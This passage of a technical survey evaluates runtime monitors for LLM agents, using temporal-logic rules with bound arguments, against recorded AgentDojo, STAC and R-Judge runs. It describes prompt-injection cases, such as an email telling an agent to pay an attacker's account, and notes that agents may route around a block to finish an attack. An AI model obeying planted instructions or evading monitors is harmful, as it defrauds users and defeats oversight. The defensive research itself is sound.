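The rule permits a payment event `E` if some earlier event `C` confirmed the same `X` and `Y`. As in MFOTL, the shared variables mean that a single confirmation must match both the recipient and the amount, so event 3 fails and event 4 passes. Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, so they can follow a file through any number of copies. Tiffany and colleagues describe FORGE's policies as written by people in advance, with rules that can depend on which actions caused which others. Xiao and colleagues point out that the policies have no temporal operators, so they can require that something happened earlier but not that an action happen later.

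### Comparison

None of the four newer languages combines nested quantifiers, built-in sums and an analysis of rules with data. Rule writers can often supply a missing feature in ordinary code, but then the formula no longer contains the whole rule. "Alternation" in the table means mixing "for every" and "for some".

| | Agent-C | AgentLTL | Sapien | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | over calls, inside fixed constructs | over lists from the trace | none, but Python can search stored calls | none |
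| Alternation | "for every call, some other call" | any nesting | only in Python | only in outside code |
| Sums and counts | through functions that read tool data | counts built in, sums in custom code | in Python, within one task | counters set up in advance |
| Duties to act later | yes, checked when the session ends | yes, scored after the run | no | yes, with reminders |
| Checking before the call | yes | yes, for rules with a definite breach | yes | yes |
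| Static analysis | the solver can test whether the rules contradict each other | none built in | none, because predicates are arbitrary Python | finds conflicts, but doesn't track values |

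## What binding arguments changes on recorded agent runs

The live tests of Agent-C and Sapien measured whole policies, so they can't separate the effect of binding an argument from the effects of call order and fixed limits. Kekatos and colleagues compared rules with and without binding, using logs of agent runs that other researchers had published instead of running agents themselves. They used MonPoly to check the same payments and emails twice, once with a rule that ignores the recipient and once with a rule that looks for the recipient in earlier events.

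### How the replay measured detection

The recordings come from three collections:

- AgentDojo supplied 6,680 runs by GPT-4o that contain planted instructions and 123 that don't. The attacker reached the goal in 1,931 of the attacked runs.
- STAC supplied its 483 chains, each of which ends in a harmful step.
- R-Judge supplied 571 records of agents' behavior, which its makers labeled unsafe (301) or safe (270).

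On AgentDojo, "detection" is the share of successful attacks in which a rule fires at any point in the run. "Benign firing" is the share of runs without an attack in which a rule fires. On STAC, an attack counts as detected only if a rule fires on the harmful last step.

A user of such a monitor wants to know whether it stops attacks and whether it keeps the agent from finishing benign tasks, which these two measures only approximate. A rule that fires in an attacked run may have fired on the user's own payment rather than the attacker's. If a rule fires in a benign run, it would have blocked a call, but the agent might still have finished the task another way.

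Some of the 123 runs labelled benign may also not be benign. AgentDojo has only 97 ordinary tasks, so at least 26 of the runs must be something else. They are probably the attackers' goals, which the benchmark also gives to the agent directly to check that it can carry them out. An alarm on a request to send money to the attacker's account should not count as false, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower than the published one.

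### Five rules without bound arguments

Each of the five general rules requires an approval before one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. For payments, the violation form is

`financial(c) AND NOT ONCE approval(c)`

As in the earlier deletion example from STAC, `c` is only the number of the run, so an approval of anything in the run counts. The results for all five rules together were:

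| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC | 71.8% | (has no harmless runs) |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for how often the rules fired on benign AgentDojo runs is 22.0% to 37.8%. On STAC, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu each flagged 347 chains. The rules did poorly on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records concern what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or a leaked secret, which rules about types of action can't detect.

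These figures are little evidence about temporal logic, because the recorded runs contain few approvals. AgentDojo's runs contain none, and a search of the tool names found them in only six STAC chains and two R-Judge records. In a run without approvals, `NOT ONCE approval(c)` is always true, so the rule reduces to `financial(c)`. Checking tool names against a list of risky words would have given nearly the same verdicts.

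In AgentDojo's banking environment, where both users and attackers want payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the benign runs. In its travel environment, where payments and exports are rare, they flagged 16.5% of the successful attacks and 11.1% of the benign runs.

In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and Kekatos and colleagues count these warnings as preventive. I would discount that figure, because a rule that fires on every payment may have fired on a payment the user asked for.

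### The same actions with the recipient bound

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. The list of past transactions is the same in both runs. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays the supplier's account, which is on the list. In the second, an email in the inbox contains a planted instruction to "pay the March difference", and the agent pays an account that appears only in that email.

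With S for the supplier's account and T for the attacker's, the events that matter are:

| | Ordinary run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| After `get_transactions` | known_payee(S) | known_payee(S) |
| At `send_money` | transfer(S) | transfer(T) |

The general payment rule fires in both runs. A rule with history but no binding, "a transfer needs some known payee before it", fires in neither, because the lookup returned S both times. Only the bound rule separates them:

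`transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE known_payee(p)`

This rule is weaker than the payment rule from the start of the report. It doesn't require user confirmation and ignores the amount, so an attacker could still make the agent pay a known supplier far too much. It also flags every first payment to a new supplier.

The rule for email has the same form. It fires if the recipient's address never appeared earlier in a field such as the sender of a message or the participants of a meeting. An address in the body of an email doesn't count. The results for GPT-4o, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, were:

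| Rule | Detection | Benign firing |
|---|---|---|
| any payment | 79.2% (75.7–82.3) | 44.0% (26.7–62.9) |
| payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% (66.1–73.6) | 24.0% (11.5–43.4) |
| any export | 42.5% (38.3–46.8) | 15.2% (7.6–28.2) |
| email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% (35.1–43.5) | 10.9% (4.7–23.0) |

Binding arguments removed a larger share of the alarms on benign runs than on attacks. For payments, it removed 45% of the alarms on benign runs and 12% of those on attacks. For email, it removed 29% and 8%.

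The benign samples are very small, though. The drop from 44.0% to 24.0% is a change from 11 alarms to 6 in 25 runs, and the drop for email is a change from 7 to 5 in 46 runs. The intervals overlap widely.

To get more data, Kekatos and colleagues pooled the benign runs of all the models in AgentDojo's archive. Binding the payee removed the alarm in 75 of 700 banking runs, and binding the recipient removed it in 37 of 1,376 office runs. Binding never added an alarm. An exact McNemar test of whether binding is equally likely to add or remove an alarm gave $p = 5.3 \times 10^{-23}$ for the banking runs and $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ for the office runs.

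Those tiny values are weaker evidence than they look. The bound rule adds a condition to the general one, so it fires only where the general rule also fires, and any change had to reduce firing. The models also attempted the same tasks, so the runs aren't independent. The size of the effect is more informative. It is 10.7 percentage points for payments and 2.7 for email, compared with 20 and 4.3 for GPT-4o alone. Across 22 models without added defenses, the payee rule lowered benign firing for 20 and left it unchanged for two, with a median reduction of 8 points.

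Binding arguments helps a full policy even less, because the policy's other rules still fire. When two of the five rules were replaced with their bound versions, the firing rate on benign runs across all four environments fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%.

Even the payee rule would be hard to use for blocking. If one session in a hundred contained a successful attack and GPT-4o's rates held, about 3% of the payee rule's alarms would be real, compared with 2% for the general payment rule.

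### What the recordings leave out

None of the three attack collections can test the payment rule, which requires a confirmation before the payment. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot confirm anything. STAC's users send 2.6 messages on average. Kekatos and colleagues searched these messages for wording that grants permission and found it in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only three.

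In the recordings of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, users send about seven messages per run, and the policies require the agent to ask before it changes data. Users give permission before the change in 52.5% of the 1,980 runs. Since 11.3% of the runs change nothing, that is 59% of the runs where permission was needed. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure attack detection. A reply such as "yes, go ahead" also doesn't include a recipient or amount, so to bind those values, the software would have to record what the agent had just proposed.

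No attack collection has timestamps either, only the order of the calls, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test timed rules such as the 24-hour limit on consent. Another timed rule limits how often an agent may operate a device. MonPoly flagged a third action within six hours but not actions spaced further apart. All its verdicts on 1,400 generated traces were correct. Because the researchers made these traces to fit the rules, the result confirms that the formulas work as intended but doesn't show how often real agents break such rules.

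For future benchmarks, they propose that each event should have twelve fields:

- the time, the session and the actor
- the tool, the type of action, the object and the recipient
- the number of the approval, the source of the data and how far that source is trusted
- the state before and after the action

The approval number would serve as the confirmation number in the single-use rule. The list has no field for an amount, so a benchmark for the payment rule should also keep the call's full arguments. The source and trust fields matter because a rule that relies on earlier events needs a reliable record of where those events came from.

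### From recordings to running agents

The detailed AgentDojo results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the τ-bench recordings come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models may be vulnerable to different attacks and make different calls, so their percentages could differ considerably.

A replay also can't show what an agent does after a block. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), another study of AgentDojo recordings, points out that this can bias the results in both directions. An agent may find a way around the block and complete the attack, or it may finish the user's task by other means. One of AgentDojo's own defenses, which restricts the agent to tools that a model selects in advance, suggests that agents can adapt. The agent completed 69.7% of the benign tasks with this defense and 67.1% without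 it.

Three systems published in October and November 2026 bind arguments while the agent runs, but none of their tests compares bound and unbound versions of the same rules.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents need such rules. In one test, small open-weight models had to look up facts about a patient, such as insurance status, and pass the results to a registration tool. The benchmark's tool returned a stored answer whatever it received, and the scoring ignored the arguments. In 68% of Qwen3's runs scored as successful and 48% of Llama 3.1's, the agent registered the patient with values that didn't match the lookups, although nobody was attacking it. With MENTOR's text feedback, no successful run had this fault, which is expected because the rule blocks every mismatch.

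With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini also completed 61% of airline tasks correctly in all five attempts, up from 34%. But MENTOR suggests a permitted call whenever it blocks one, so binding arguments may account for only part of the gain.

AgentCap ties a payment's recipient to the user's request or to other data trusted under the policy. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested the system on AgentDojo, and none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. But AgentCap allows a call only if it passes seven checks, and the researchers ran each condition once, so we can't attribute the result to the recipient check.

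*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses 98 first-order rules for 207 tasks. One rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that no flight on the same reservation has already left. Soteria verifies a plan before the agent starts, then monitors each call. No run under Soteria broke a rule with any of four models. On 50 airline tasks, adding the monitor to the verified plans cut violations from 12 to 0 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 22 to 0 with Gemini 3 Flash. The share of tasks completed, whether or not the agent followed the rules, rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. Blocking calls therefore didn't reduce completion here, though each figure comes from a single run.

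"No violations" means only that the runs satisfied the formulas, some of which are looser than the policy. The airline pays 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another checks that some flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that paid 100 dollars per passenger for a delay would satisfy both formulas but break the airline's policy.
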